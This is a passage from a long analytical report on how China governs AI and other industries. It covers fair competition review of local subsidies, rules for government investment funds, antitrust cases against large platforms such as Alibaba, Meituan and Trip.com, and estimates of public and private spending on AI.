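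The remaining question is whether the machinery maker is a "specific" company. If the commission chose it by name, the grant is a selective subsidy and Article 10 bars it. If the city held an open competition with published criteria, such as a minimum investment and a measured fall in defects, the machinery maker is just one of the companies that qualified, and the grant can go ahead. The size of the grant, 20 million yuan, does not affect the result.

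The scheme's entry conditions could still conflict with the rules. Shanghai cannot require a manufacturer from Jiangsu to move its registration or pay its tax in the city to get a grant. It is less clear whether Shanghai may limit the scheme to factories already in the city. The subsidy rule is meant to stop cities from luring companies away from other places, and a city has an ordinary reason to spend its budget on local factories. But a factory that gets a grant may compete with one across the provincial border.

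If the commission insisted on naming the company, it would have to use an exception. It could argue that the production line advances Chinese technology, set a closing date and publish its reasons. It would struggle to show that no less harmful alternative exists, because it could hold an open competition instead. A rival that missed out could complain to the regulator. If the complaint succeeded, the city would have to correct the scheme, but the machinery maker might not have to return money it had already spent.

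### Government investment funds

The review was designed to check policies that favour some companies over others. An investment fund has to choose companies, so the State Council has written separate rules for funds started with public money. These rules apply to all industries, including AI.

The rules were mainly a response to duplication among government investment funds. China had more than 2,000 of these funds by mid-2024, and He Jie, a member of the national political advisory body, complained that they often backed the same things and attracted too little outside capital. Yang (2025), in *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图*, quotes him and reports that institutions wholly or partly controlled by the state supplied over 80 percent of the capital committed to private equity and venture capital. With so much public money in the market, a new city fund may displace the private investors it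 was supposed to attract.

In January 2025 the General Office of the State Council (2025) issued rules for local government investment funds. County governments must "strictly control" new funds, and richer counties that need one must ask a higher-level government. In principle, a government should not have two funds in the same industry. It may not set up a fund to attract companies to its area, and the General Office encourages governments to reduce or drop the share that a fund must invest locally. The rules also forbid local governments to borrow unlawfully for their contributions or to force state-owned companies and banks to contribute.

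The ban on duplicate funds applies only within a single government, so two neighbouring cities can each have an AI fund. To deal with rivalry between cities, the General Office relied on provincial governments to coordinate the funds in their area, and on the NDRC to steer investment away from industries with too much capacity. Both tasks require judgements about future demand, which are much harder to check than compliance with a ban.

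Trial rules on investment by government funds followed in December 2025, according to the rating agency Dagong's *政策组合拳落地，政府投资基金迈入高质量发展新阶段*. The rules, which the NDRC interprets, bar these funds from investing in industries that the national catalogue classes as restricted or obsolete. This ban is more likely to exclude an outdated steel process than an AI company. Even in industries that the state encourages, officials must assess the case for investing and avoid "blindly following the crowd".

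Each province must also draw up a list of priority industries for its funds, which it may normally change only once a year. The trial rules require the list to use the national classification of industries for its two upper levels and to name particular industries at the third. That should make it harder for a city to describe any fashionable project as a priority. But provinces only have to file their lists with the NDRC, and the trial rules allow every province to choose AI.

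Existing funds get more time. Those whose investments break the rules, or overlap heavily with similar funds in the same area, must adjust and close in an orderly way when their term ends. A fund with years left in its term may keep its stakes in an overcrowded industry long after officials recognise the duplication.

The limit on counties became tighter in June 2026. The State Council's General Office now bars counties and urban districts in principle from setting up new government funds, according to *从扩规模到提质量*, an analysis for Dagong (Wang, 2026). Exceptions need approval from a higher level of government. Governments that already have a fund of one type should not normally start another, and they must now work to merge similar funds, which was previously only encouraged. Wang expects almost no new county funds for a year or two. The rules restrict who may invest, but they do not prevent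 a provincial or city fund from putting the same money into AI.

### Support for building AI and for using it

The General Office divides government funds into two types, which affects AI. Venture capital funds should back young, small companies that work on difficult technology. Governments may pay a larger share of these funds, leave the money in for longer and wait longer before judging performance. Industry funds should strengthen supply chains, upgrade traditional industries and develop new ones.

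The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in their notes to the document, give AI as an example of the difficult technology that venture capital funds should back, so AI start-ups can benefit from the looser conditions. A textile mill that wants to use AI must seek money from an industry fund or apply for a grant. It may prefer the grant because it does not have to give up shares.

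In May 2025 the government of Xiamen, a port city in Fujian, cited the January guidance as the basis for its own measures in *厦门市运用政府投资基金赋能产业链发展的若干措施* (Xiamen municipal government, 2025). It directed a fund of 5 billion yuan towards biomedicine, AI and the low-altitude economy (drones, air taxis and other low-flying aircraft). Three to five professional investment firms were to help run the fund.

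Xiamen set more generous terms for a second 5-billion-yuan fund, for technology start-ups. It raised the limit on the government's share to 70 percent and allowed the funds it joins to run for up to 12 years. At least 30 percent of direct investment must go to companies at the seed or start-up stage. Managers can decide quickly on investments below 5 million yuan. None of these terms limits how much the fund can invest in AI.

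Most of this follows the guidance closely, but one of Xiamen's rules may not. The city judges the firms that help run the first fund partly on how many projects materialise, and uses the results to decide how much public money to provide next. In Chinese investment policy, "materialise" usually means that a project settles in the city. If it does here, Xiamen has kept an incentive to attract companies, even though the State Council does not want governments to set up funds for that purpose.

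### Warnings from 2024 to October 2026

Xi has repeatedly warned against too many places investing in the same technology. In March 2024 he told officials to prevent a rush, a bubble and a single model of development, according to 中国矿业大学保卫处党支部's *保卫处党支部2024年4月份学习资料* (2024), a collection of his remarks for a university Party branch. In July 2025 he applied the warning to AI, asking whether every province should do the same. The NDRC warned against disorderly competition in AI in August 2025, the month the State Council released AI Plus.

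In the October 2026 Opinion, the Central Committee and the State Council "strictly prohibit" officials from misusing policy in the name of new quality productive forces. An example would be a city calling an ordinary property project an "AI industrial park" to get cheap land. They also go further than earlier rules by promising to hold people responsible when a rush or blind investment causes major losses.

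It is hard to judge how much this liability deters officials, because the Opinion does not define blind investment or a major loss and gives no scale of penalties. Officials also become liable only after the money has been spent. Those who copy a neighbour's computing project get credit for the construction now, while the losses may appear years later, after someone else has taken over.

The threat could also conflict with the rules on investment funds. In January 2025 the General Office told governments to tolerate normal investment risk and to excuse fund managers who had acted diligently. Many companies in a start-up fund are likely to fail, and if an AI fund loses half its money, investigators might disagree about whether the cause was bad luck or blind investment. Cautious officials could respond by backing safe, established companies, leaving young ones short of capital. A written assessment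 of the project, made before the investment, would be the natural defence against an accusation of blind investment.

On 16 October, a week after the Opinion appeared, Xi visited Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. It has fewer than two million people and plans for nearly 90 data centres, according to the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk's *習近平視察內蒙古 算力產業罕見示警盲目內捲* (2026). Its computing capacity had reached 190,000 petaflops by August, more than 90 percent of it for AI. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.)

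Xi asked Ulanqab to turn its computing power into wider economic growth. He said his greatest worry was disorderly development, in which everyone rushes into an industry and later rushes out, leaving people discouraged. He also criticised involution and places that expand without regard to their own conditions. Ulanqab has a cool climate and plenty of renewable electricity, and it is fairly close to Beijing. His warning therefore applies better to cities that want data centres but lack these advantages, and he did not order Ulanqab to stop building.

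The NDRC explained at a briefing on 20 October how it would apply the Opinion. Ren Zhongbao, deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, said local governments must show that they have the right foundations before choosing an industry or proposing a large project. Guo (2026), in *国家发展改革委：发展新质生产力坚决避免“一哄而上”*, reports that the NDRC will coordinate national and provincial plans for future industries and new pillar industries. Provincial planners will have to control what cities and counties include in their own plans. Ren also told officials to uphold the ban on misusing policy and respect the existing limits on involution and on harmful competition for investors.

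Ren gave hydrogen as an example of a sector that needed intervention. The NDRC is preparing a plan for where to locate large hydrogen projects, based on national need, the maturity of the technology and local resources. The plan comes closer to direct control of investment than anything in the competition rules. Ren did not announce a similar plan for AI.

### How far the rules bind

Some of the evidence that the rules work is older. Yan and Li (2023), in *公平竞争审查与政府补贴竞争中性*, studied subsidies before and after governments introduced the fair competition review and found that the gap between what state-owned and private companies received narrowed significantly. The effect varied with local and industry conditions, including how important small businesses were to the regional economy and how much of companies' research spending came from the government.

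This is encouraging, because the review did not yet have the legal force it gained in 2024. It suggests that officials can change how they distribute subsidies when they have to justify their choices. But the gap between state-owned and private companies can narrow whether total spending rises or falls. Yan and Li also did not test whether the review prevents cities from supporting the same industry.

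Regulators have acted against some local governments. In January 2021, the market regulator in Henan province began investigating the Hebi city government over a notice that encouraged state-owned companies of provincial rank or above, state-controlled companies and well-known private companies to take part in building a new district. This put smaller private companies at a disadvantage. In Chengdu, the agency that manages the city's state-owned companies told them to choose local state-owned insurers when price and service were equal. The law firm Guantao's *公平竞争审查之“对不同所有制、地区、组织形式的经营者实施不合理的差别化待遇”* describes both cases.

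These cases show that a province will challenge a city, and that a regulator can object to a preference even when it appears in meeting minutes, as it did in Chengdu. They are weaker evidence about AI subsidies because both arose under earlier rules and neither involved a grant to a technology company. They concerned preferential access to contracts for companies in construction and insurance.

The regulator itself provides better evidence of evasion. In March 2026 SAMR proposed changes to its implementing measures, and its explanatory note to the draft (2026) lists problems that had arisen in little over a year. Some local governments had issued measures without a review, and others had issued them unchanged despite objections. Spot checks had found a few places and departments that broke the rules repeatedly. SAMR also wanted to stop officials from applying the exceptions too broadly.

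SAMR had good reason to present its own system favorably, so these admissions are credible. However, the note does not give the number of breaches, and it also says that regulators had found and removed some harmful measures. It supports the view that compliance is uneven, but not that officials generally ignore the rules.

The proposed amendments address what SAMR sees as weaknesses in the review system. A local regulator that accepts an exception would have to notify the regulator above it within 15 working days. Drafters who rely on an exception would need an outside assessment, unless the measure is confidential. They would also have to attach a favourable review when they send a measure to their government for approval. The review would also cover companies that officials hire to attract investors, so that officials could not use them to avoid it. SAMR took comments on the draft until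 24 April 2026.

Much of the duplication would remain even if every city complied fully with the rules. Zhu (2026), in *不能一哄而上，国家发改委再发声*, reports a count by the Yicai research institute of 291 published city plans for 2026 to 2030. The low-altitude economy appears in 257 of them as an emerging or future industry, up from 23 in the previous round. The count does not cover AI, but it shows how widely cities still choose the same new industry after two years of warnings. All 257 cities could offer open subsidies with objective conditions and pass their fair competition reviews. The review covers only whether a city treats companies equally, so planners have to judge whether the country needs that many clusters of drone makers.

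## Competition cases against large technology platforms

Fair competition review restrains officials who want to favour a company, while the Anti-Monopoly Law applies mainly to companies. SAMR has used the law against Alibaba, Meituan, Tencent and Trip.com. These cases are relevant to AI because large platforms, companies whose online services connect many users or sellers, fund much of China's AI development.

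The current *Anti-Monopoly Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2022) prohibits agreements that restrict competition, abuse of a dominant position, and mergers that would restrict competition. It does not forbid a company to be large or to dominate a market.

### Dominance, abuse and fines

A company is dominant if it can control prices, quantities or other terms in a market, or keep competitors out. SAMR may presume dominance when one company has half the market, two together have two-thirds, or three together have three-quarters. The two- and three-company thresholds do not apply to a company with less than a tenth of the market.

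If three delivery apps have 45, 30 and 8 percent of a market, SAMR cannot presume that the largest is dominant on its own. It may presume that the top two are both dominant because they have 75 percent together, but the third is too small to be included. Either of the top two can then produce evidence that it is not dominant. SAMR also considers a company's money and technology, how much others depend on it, and how hard the market is to enter.

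The result often depends on how SAMR defines the market. A website that handles most online hotel bookings may handle only a small share of all hotel bookings, including those that guests make by phone.

Once SAMR has established dominance, it must show abuse. The law lists these practices:

- selling at unfairly high prices or buying at unfairly low ones
- selling below cost
- refusing to deal
- demanding exclusivity
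- tying one product to another, or imposing other unreasonable terms
- treating equivalent trading partners differently

A company may defend any of these except unfair pricing by showing a justifiable reason. SAMR can also add other practices to the list.

When a company abuses a dominant market position, SAMR orders it to stop, confiscates its illegal gains and fines it between 1 and 10 percent of its previous year's turnover. The rate depends on how serious the abuse was, how long it lasted and how far the company has undone the damage.

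The 2022 amendment allows SAMR to multiply a fine by two to five in extremely serious cases. This raises the maximum to 50 percent of annual revenue (Bush, Ding and Xu, *The Amended PRC Anti-Monopoly Law*, 2022). The amendment also bans companies from using data, algorithms or platform rules to commit an abuse, according to Mondaq's *Antimonopoly Law of China Amended* (2022). The maximum fine for completing a merger without approval rose from 500,000 yuan, a trivial sum for a platform, to 5 million yuan if the merger is harmless and 10 percent of turnover if it restricts competition.

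The law leaves room for industrial policy. The Party leads antitrust work, and SAMR must consider how a merger would affect the national economy. It may approve a merger that restricts competition if the companies prove that it serves the public interest. Two chipmakers seeking to merge could use that provision to argue that China needs a single strong producer.

### Alibaba, Meituan and Tencent

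In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. That December, as DW reported, regulators began investigating Alibaba for forbidding merchants to sell on rival sites. The timing makes a political motive plausible, but the practice was long-standing, and China's antimonopoly law had prohibited unjustified exclusive dealing since it took effect in 2008.

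SAMR announced its decision on 10 April 2021. According to a stock-exchange filing by Alibaba, it took the company's 2019 sales in China and applied a rate of 4 percent:

455.712 billion yuan × 0.04 = 18.228 billion yuan

The law allowed a fine of 4.6 billion to 45.6 billion yuan. Alibaba's fine was well below the maximum but still three times the previous record, which the American chipmaker Qualcomm paid in 2015, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Fined $2.8 Billion in Landmark China Antitrust Ruling* (2021).

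Alibaba also had to end its exclusivity policies and report on its compliance for three years. Its executives expected neither the fine nor the end of exclusivity to have a material effect on the business, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*. They had reason to reassure investors, but if they were right, merchants stayed with Alibaba mainly to reach its customers, and ending exclusivity helped rivals less than one might expect from the size of the fine.

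In October 2021 SAMR found that Meituan, the largest food-delivery platform, had pressed restaurants into exclusive contracts. The regulator fined the company 3.44 billion yuan, or 3 percent of its 2020 domestic sales, and made it return 1.29 billion yuan in deposits taken to enforce exclusivity.

The two Tencent cases concerned mergers. In 2016 Tencent bought a rival music company without notifying the Ministry of Commerce, which reviewed mergers until SAMR took over in 2018. The purchase gave Tencent more than 80 percent of the music that record labels licensed exclusively. In July 2021 SAMR fined it 500,000 yuan, then the maximum, and gave it 30 days to end most of its exclusive licences. Losing exclusivity mattered far more to Tencent than the fine, because other music services could now offer the same songs.

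Two weeks earlier SAMR had blocked a merger of Huya and Douyu, the two largest sites for watching other people play video games. Tencent already controlled Huya and shared control of Douyu, and together the sites had over 70 percent of the market by revenue. Tencent was also a leading owner of the games that their streamers played, and a merged company under Tencent could have denied those games to competing sites. Unlike the music order, this decision came before the companies had combined.

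### Why the campaign eased

The leadership began to wind down the campaign in early 2022. In March a State Council committee under Vice-Premier Liu He called on regulators to finish "rectifying" the large platforms as soon as possible. The Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, repeated the message in April and promised to replace the campaign with routine supervision. Shanghai was in lockdown and the property market was falling, so the government needed private companies to invest and hire.

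AI probably did not prompt the change, since it came months before the release of ChatGPT. But competition with American AI companies later gave the government another reason to keep the platforms willing to invest. In February 2025 Xi invited Ma and other technology executives to a meeting in Beijing, a public sign that they were back in favour.

SAMR continued to supervise the platforms, and in December 2025 it promised both routine oversight and support for innovation, according to Caixin's *China Tightens Antitrust Oversight of Online Platforms* (2025). Much of this work did not involve formal penalties. Slaughter and May's *A look back at the Year of the Snake*, which covers the year to February 2026, notes that abuse-of-dominance cases within China still focused on utilities and medicines. For platforms, SAMR combined antitrust law with unfair-competition law and "soft" measures such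 as meetings with executives.

### The food-delivery subsidy war

In 2025 Meituan, Alibaba and JD.com spent heavily on discounts to win food-delivery customers. According to China Central Television's *外卖平台，不得如此“补贴”！* (2026), the contest cost the three companies about 173 billion yuan in profit that year, roughly what the whole industry had earned in five years at its peak.

Restaurants paid part of the cost of platform promotions. In one promotion that Beijing's market regulator described, the platform contributed at least 1 yuan once a restaurant had contributed 6 yuan. In another, a restaurant received only 1.25 yuan for dumplings priced at 18 yuan.

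The Anti-Monopoly Law is poorly suited to this problem because it forbids selling below cost only where a company is dominant, and here three rich companies were competing for the market. The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since 15 October 2025, applies whether or not a company is dominant. It raises penalties and adds offences covering data misuse and below-cost pricing by platforms, according to Gibson Dunn's *Antitrust in China*.

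The State Council's anti-monopoly commission also investigated the sector. It found that platforms had used their capital to capture market share and had pressed merchants to join in, as Yin (2026), in *New rules worked out to tighten scrutiny of food delivery platforms*, reports. In June 2026 SAMR published ten draft rules and took comments until 17 July. Under the draft, platforms may not:

- use large, long-running subsidies to shut out competitors
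- force merchants to take part, or make merchants or riders pay
- run promotions that cause merchants to sell below cost

They would also have to publish where the subsidy money came from, how much they spent and what effects they expected.

The draft would protect restaurants, but it might also protect the leading platform. Companies would have to pay for subsidies from lawful sources such as their own operating profits. Newcomers usually lack the profits of an established company and have only their investors' money, yet discounts are one of the few ways they can persuade customers to switch. The draft covers only food delivery, but a similar rule for AI would be even stricter, since many developers offer chatbots free while they lose money.

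### Trip.com and the lowest-price clause

SAMR opened an investigation into Trip.com, China's leading online travel company, in January 2026 after hotels complained. On 25 July it ruled that the company had abused its dominance in online hotel booking. According to China Daily's *Trip.com hit with massive fine, penalty* (2026), the abuse had gone on since 2020 and took two forms. Hotels with a "special" label got more prominence if they sold rooms online only through Trip.com. Other hotels had to give Trip.com their lowest online price, and the company enforced this by automatically changing their prices, reducing their traffic and deducting money from their deposits.

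A lowest-price guarantee weakens competition between booking websites, even though it sounds good for guests. Suppose Trip.com charges a hotel 15 percent commission and a rival charges 10 percent. To keep 85 yuan, the hotel must charge 100 on Trip.com but only about 94 on the rival site. If it charges 94 there, the guarantee requires it to charge 94 on Trip.com as well, where it would keep only about 80. The hotel will probably charge 100 on both sites, so the rival gains no customers from its lower commission.

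SAMR had never before punished such a clause as an abuse in its own right, according to Jiao Haitao, a law professor quoted in China Daily. The fine's rate was also the highest in any Chinese platform case.

| Company and year of decision | Domestic sales used (billion yuan) | Rate | Fine (billion yuan) | Other payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 2021 | 455.7 | 4% | 18.2 | None |
| Meituan, 2021 | 114.7 | 3% | 3.4 | 1.29 billion returned to restaurants |
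| Trip.com, 2026 | About 47 | 7.5% | 3.5 | 1.66 billion confiscated; 0.12 billion returned to hotels |

Trip.com accepted the decision and announced 19 corrective measures, according to Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026). Whether hotels gain will depend partly on commissions, which the ruling did not cap. A homestay association in Yunnan province told Xinhua that platforms there had raised commissions from 8–10 percent to 12–18 percent over several years.

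In September 2026 Beijing's market regulator began investigating four more booking companies, including units of Meituan and Alibaba. AsiaOne's *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (2026) calls these antitrust cases in its headline, but its text refers to unfair-competition law, which would not require the regulator to show that any of the four is dominant.

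### Mergers under the new powers

SAMR can now review a merger that is too small for compulsory notification if there is evidence that it may restrict competition. It first used this power against a platform when Meituan bought a stake in Maiyatian, whose software lets shops choose between several delivery companies.

The two had more than half of the market for such software in 2024, according to IT之家's *市场监管总局谈“美团收购麦芽田股权案”* (2026). SAMR worried that Meituan could steer shops away from other couriers, and that deliveries for rival shopping platforms would become less reliable. Meituan offered commitments, and SAMR held a public hearing on them with competitors, couriers and merchants on 18 September 2026. It was still reviewing the deal on 10 October.

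In May 2026, SAMR approved a larger purchase, Tencent's acquisition of the audio platform Ximalaya. According to a DoNews summary, the conditions prohibit Tencent from raising prices, signing exclusive deals, tying products together or stopping presenters from using other platforms. Tencent then agreed to end its existing exclusive audio licences. SAMR thus dealt with exclusive content before the purchase, rather than five years afterwards as it had with music.

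Chinese regulators still rarely block mergers. The law firm Slaughter and May counts two blocked between January 2025 and February 2026, one in medicines and one in gas. Regulators approved six others with conditions, and none of those was a purchase by a Chinese platform.

### What the campaign did to investment

One argument for the campaign is that it made room for rivals. JD.com entered food delivery in 2025, when Meituan could no longer demand exclusivity from restaurants. This may have helped, because a new delivery service needs restaurants before it can attract customers. But JD.com also had plenty of money and its own delivery network, and it entered more than three years after the Meituan decision. The subsidy war that followed shows that a large company could challenge Meituan, but it provides little evidence about whether a start-up could.

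The campaign's defenders also credit it with moving capital from shopping apps to factories and chips. Such a shift fits official policy, but it is doubtful that the campaign caused it. The government set up its chip fund in 2014, before the campaign began, and American export controls gave investors a strong reason to back Chinese suppliers whatever happened to the platforms. Money that left a platform could also have gone into bonds or out of the country.

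Critics argue that the campaign reduced AI investment in China. The fines can explain little of any such loss. Those on Alibaba, Meituan and Trip.com total about 25 billion yuan, while the subsidy war over meals cost three platforms nearly seven times as much in a single year.

Uncertainty could have done more damage. Investors who back a start-up often hope to sell it to a large platform later. If regulators may block the sale, or the platform is afraid to buy, the start-up is worth less from the start. Alibaba's share price is also consistent with harm from uncertainty. It fell sharply when SAMR announced the investigation and rose on the first trading day after the fine, which suggests that investors had feared something worse. However, this evidence covers only two days at one company, and other news also moves share prices.

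The effect on start-ups is hard to measure because so much else happened at the same time. In July 2021 alone, SAMR decided both Tencent cases, the internet regulator ordered the ride-hailing company Didi out of app stores days after it listed in New York, and the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. New laws on data security and personal information took effect in September and November. From February 2022, platforms with data on more than a million users needed a security review before listing abroad, and Shanghai's lockdown began the next month.

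A fall in venture capital or platform jobs over those two years therefore cannot be attributed to antitrust policy. Researchers can remove part of the pandemic's effect by comparing start-ups in markets where SAMR intervened with start-ups elsewhere, but this would not remove the effects of the data laws or the listing rules, which also fell hardest on internet companies. It would be more reliable to compare internet companies that faced the same data rules but depended to different degrees on a platform under investigation. A company selling software to Alibaba's merchants, for example, could gain from the end of exclusivity even as its chances of listing in New York worsened.

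### Whether any rule limits concentration in AI

The Anti-Monopoly Law applies to AI companies as it does to others, but it does not cap the share of computing power, models or investment that one company may control. In January 2026 Wu Zhenguo, a former head of antitrust enforcement at SAMR, called for guidelines specific to AI. According to MLex's *China urged to fast-track AI antitrust guidelines as competition risks mount* (2026), he warned about control of data, algorithms that lock users in, and closed-source ecosystems.

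SAMR has so far dealt with AI mainly through unfair-competition law. In February 2026 it published five model cases from the AI industry, which National Law Review's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Five Typical Cases* (2026) presents as part of SAMR's intellectual property work. Such cases can protect an AI developer from dishonest rivals, but they do not determine whether the developer itself has too much power.

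A week later SAMR summoned Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Meituan and other platforms and warned them about aggressive promotions, as Caixin's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein In Cutthroat Competition* (2026) reports. The law firm CMS suggests in *China regulatory update* that the reason may have been the cash gifts, or "red envelopes", that companies used to promote their AI apps before the Chinese New Year. SAMR also issued new antitrust compliance guidelines for platforms that month, covering eight areas of risk.

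Bundling is the practice most likely to bring an AI assistant within the existing law. Suppose a company with a dominant messaging app built its own assistant into the app and gave users no way to remove it. SAMR would have to show that the company dominates messaging, that the assistant is a separate product and that the company had no good reason to combine them. The company would answer that the assistant is a feature of the app, like search. SAMR would have a stronger case if the company also blocked rival assistants from the app, because that could count as a refusal to deal.

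The Ximalaya conditions show that SAMR is willing to forbid tying when it approves a merger. In December 2025, it issued its first formal guidance on mergers between companies that do not compete directly, according to Freshfields' *A more complete playbook*. The guidance would apply if a shopping platform bought the developer of an AI model that its competitors use.

Many links between platforms and AI start-ups do not involve a takeover. Merger rules apply only when a buyer gains control or decisive influence. A platform could buy 10 percent of each of five AI developers and supply all of them with computing power without having to notify a merger. The developers might still hesitate to compete with their common investor. SAMR could intervene if the platform abused a dominant position in cloud computing, but it would first have to prove that the platform was dominant.

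Government policy also favours some concentration. The industry ministry's plan for AI in manufacturing aims for two or three companies that dominate their ecosystems, and a regulator would find it awkward to break up companies that another part of the government had set out to create. The October 2026 Opinion calls for stronger antitrust enforcement but sets no limit for AI.

SAMR plans to combine enforcement with support for new industries through 2030. According to China News Service's *市场监管总局：依法规制平台企业新型垄断行为* (2026), Wang Shizhong, head of SAMR's competition coordination department, said on 2 December that SAMR would revise its guidelines for platforms and other key areas. It will study algorithms that help companies fix prices, as well as "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a young rival to remove it. It will also create a fast track for merger reviews in chips, embodied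 intelligence and other new industries. A fast track would help a robot start-up that needs a buyer but leave officials less time to assess whether the buyer wants to develop the start-up's technology or shut it down.

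## Accounts of who received public and private money

Neither the subsidy rules nor the Anti-Monopoly Law caps investment in AI. To find out how much money AI and the older industries receive, researchers have to piece together company reports, fund registers and estimates by banks and rating agencies.

These figures measure different things. A fund's capital is the sum its investors have promised, and the fund may take years to spend it. The size of a loan programme is the amount that banks may lend, which borrowers must repay. For example, if the central bank's 500-billion-yuan facility for technology firms and factory equipment lowered the interest rate on the full amount by one percentage point, borrowers would save 5 billion yuan a year.

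### The total in 2019

The estimate of at least 1.7 percent of GDP in 2019 comes from *Red Ink* (DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy 2022), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. *Red Ink* counts only support that aims to shift resources towards particular firms or sectors, and leaves out education, infrastructure, farm subsidies and any policy that could not be quantified. The total of $248 billion was slightly more than the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate of China's defence spending that year. South Korea, which ranked second among the eight economies compared, spent less than half as much relative to GDP.

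The estimate depends heavily on assumptions, and changing them later almost tripled it. In *Red Ink*, DiPippo and colleagues warned that other data on cheap credit, guidance funds, unlisted companies and state-owned enterprises' debts to suppliers would give a higher total. Kennedy later adjusted the assumptions and arrived at 4.9 percent of GDP, or about $700 billion, as The Wire China reported.

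Both totals combine all industries and predate the AI boom. They show how large state support already was, but not how it was divided between old and new industries.

### Government funds as venture capitalists

A venture capital fund buys shares in young companies and hopes to sell them at a profit. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces how much of this money Chinese governments put into AI companies. It combines two commercial databases of investment deals with China's company register and covers 1,863 government funds from 2000 to 2023.

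Almost three-quarters of the money went to companies indirectly. For example, a city fund may buy a share of a second fund, which then buys shares in a robot maker. The economists therefore followed the ownership records through up to four layers and linked more than 90 percent of the money to companies that produce goods or services.

Researchers found that government funds had invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms, or 23 percent of everything the funds invested. Private funds put a similar share, 21 percent, into AI.

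The economists describe $912 billion as both the government funds' total capital and the amount the funds invested. The second description fits their other numbers better. If $184 billion is 23 percent of the money they could trace, they traced about $800 billion, or nearly 90 percent of $912 billion.

Public and private investors chose different companies. Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, while government funds are spread more evenly and provide more of the funding in poorer places. Private funds also picked firms with a stronger record, which at the time of investment had produced on average three times as much software as firms with government backing.

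Software output then grew faster at the government-backed firms, rising around 500 percent by the end of 2023. A low starting point may explain part of this. For example, a firm that starts with two software products and grows 500 percent ends up with 12, while a firm that starts with six and grows 400 percent ends up with 30. The second firm adds more than twice as many products despite its slower growth. In the actual data, firms with private backing had still produced more software in total.

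Government and private investors both bought shares in 4,115 of the AI firms, and the government invested first in about 71 percent of them. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company itself than when the money had passed through another fund. This pattern was strongest among firms that had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues suggest that private investors treat a direct government stake as useful information, since a company's prospects in China depend so much on official policy.

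This is some evidence that public funds do not merely displace private investors. But the order of investment does not prove that public investment led to private investment. Officials may have found firms that private investors would have found a year later anyway. The databases also lean towards prominent and successful deals, and a count of software products does not measure sales or quality. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* concludes that it remains unclear whether the innovation was worth such large sums.

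### National funds and support for factories

In January 2025, the central government set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which has 60 billion yuan for early-stage projects in computing power, algorithms, data and applications, according to Cao in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*. Robots are one of the fund's priorities.

Part of the 60 billion comes from the third round of the Big Fund, the state's chip fund, so adding the two funds together counts some of the money twice. The Big Fund is by far the larger of the two. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports a second round of 204 billion yuan in 2019, which brings the total for the three rounds to about 687 billion.

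Officials have also projected 2 trillion yuan of investment in national data infrastructure over five years, an average of 400 billion yuan a year. This is a forecast of total investment, not a government budget. When the figure reappeared in the news in June 2026, Trivium China (2026) pointed out that officials had announced it in January 2025.

Traditional industries have no single fund comparable to these. In 2025 the central government put 300 billion yuan into consumer trade-ins, five times the total capital of the national AI fund. That money helped makers of refrigerators and washing machines, but also the emerging electric-car industry. The central bank's lending facility also supports both traditional and emerging industries. The state does not get back what it spends on trade-in discounts, whereas the AI fund receives shares that it may be able to sell.

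The Kiel Institute, a German research institute, found that more than 99 percent of a sample of 5,260 listed companies received direct subsidies in 2022, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank. The subsidies totaled €35.3 billion, double the amount in 2015 and about €6.7 million per company. Many makers of steel, cloth and machinery must therefore be among the recipients, but their share cannot be worked out from the total.

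### What the technology companies spend

Private companies and the state-owned telecoms operators now invest far more in AI than the national AI fund could. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, projects that spending on AI infrastructure, mostly data centres and their chips, will reach 932 billion yuan in 2026, 103 percent more than in 2025, and more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027.

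The figures are consistent with one another. Growth of 103 percent implies about 459 billion yuan in 2025. Rhodium expects growth of 39 percent in 2027, which would bring the total to 1.3 trillion yuan. Its dollar figure of $193 billion matches that total. "More than 1.2 trillion" is therefore cautious.

It is less clear which companies the total covers. Rhodium Group describes a survey of 13 listed firms:

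- Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu
- Huawei and the three big telecoms operators
- the AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax
- four operators of data centres

Huawei is not publicly traded. More importantly, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is not on the list, yet Rhodium names ByteDance's spending plan as the largest contributor to growth in 2026, so the total appears to include at least one company outside the 13.

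ByteDance's plan is also very uncertain. Early 2026 reports put it at 160 billion yuan for the year, while later ones mentioned as much as $70 billion a year, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia's second-biggest loan this year*. The higher figure is about 470 billion yuan at Rhodium's exchange rate, and the difference between the two equals a third of Rhodium's total for the whole group.

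Other forecasts help to check the total. Caixin Global reports a forecast by the rating agency Moody's, *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* (The Daily Star) reports Bank of America's, and *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (Bamboo Works) reports Goldman Sachs's.

| Forecaster | Companies covered | 2025 ($ billion) | 2026 ($ billion) | 2027 ($ billion) |
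|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium | Technology, telecoms and data-centre companies | About 68 | 139 | 193 |
| Moody's | Leading technology companies | About 65 | 140–165 | 140–165 |
| Bank of America, August 2025 | All of China | Up to 98 | – | – |
| Goldman Sachs, late 2025 | Leading internet companies | – | Over 70 | – |

Rhodium's and Moody's figures for 2025 and 2026 are close, even though their lists of companies probably differ. For 2027, Rhodium's figure is well above the top of Moody's range. Goldman's 2026 forecast is only half as high as the other two, which is unsurprising because it is the oldest and covers the narrowest group.

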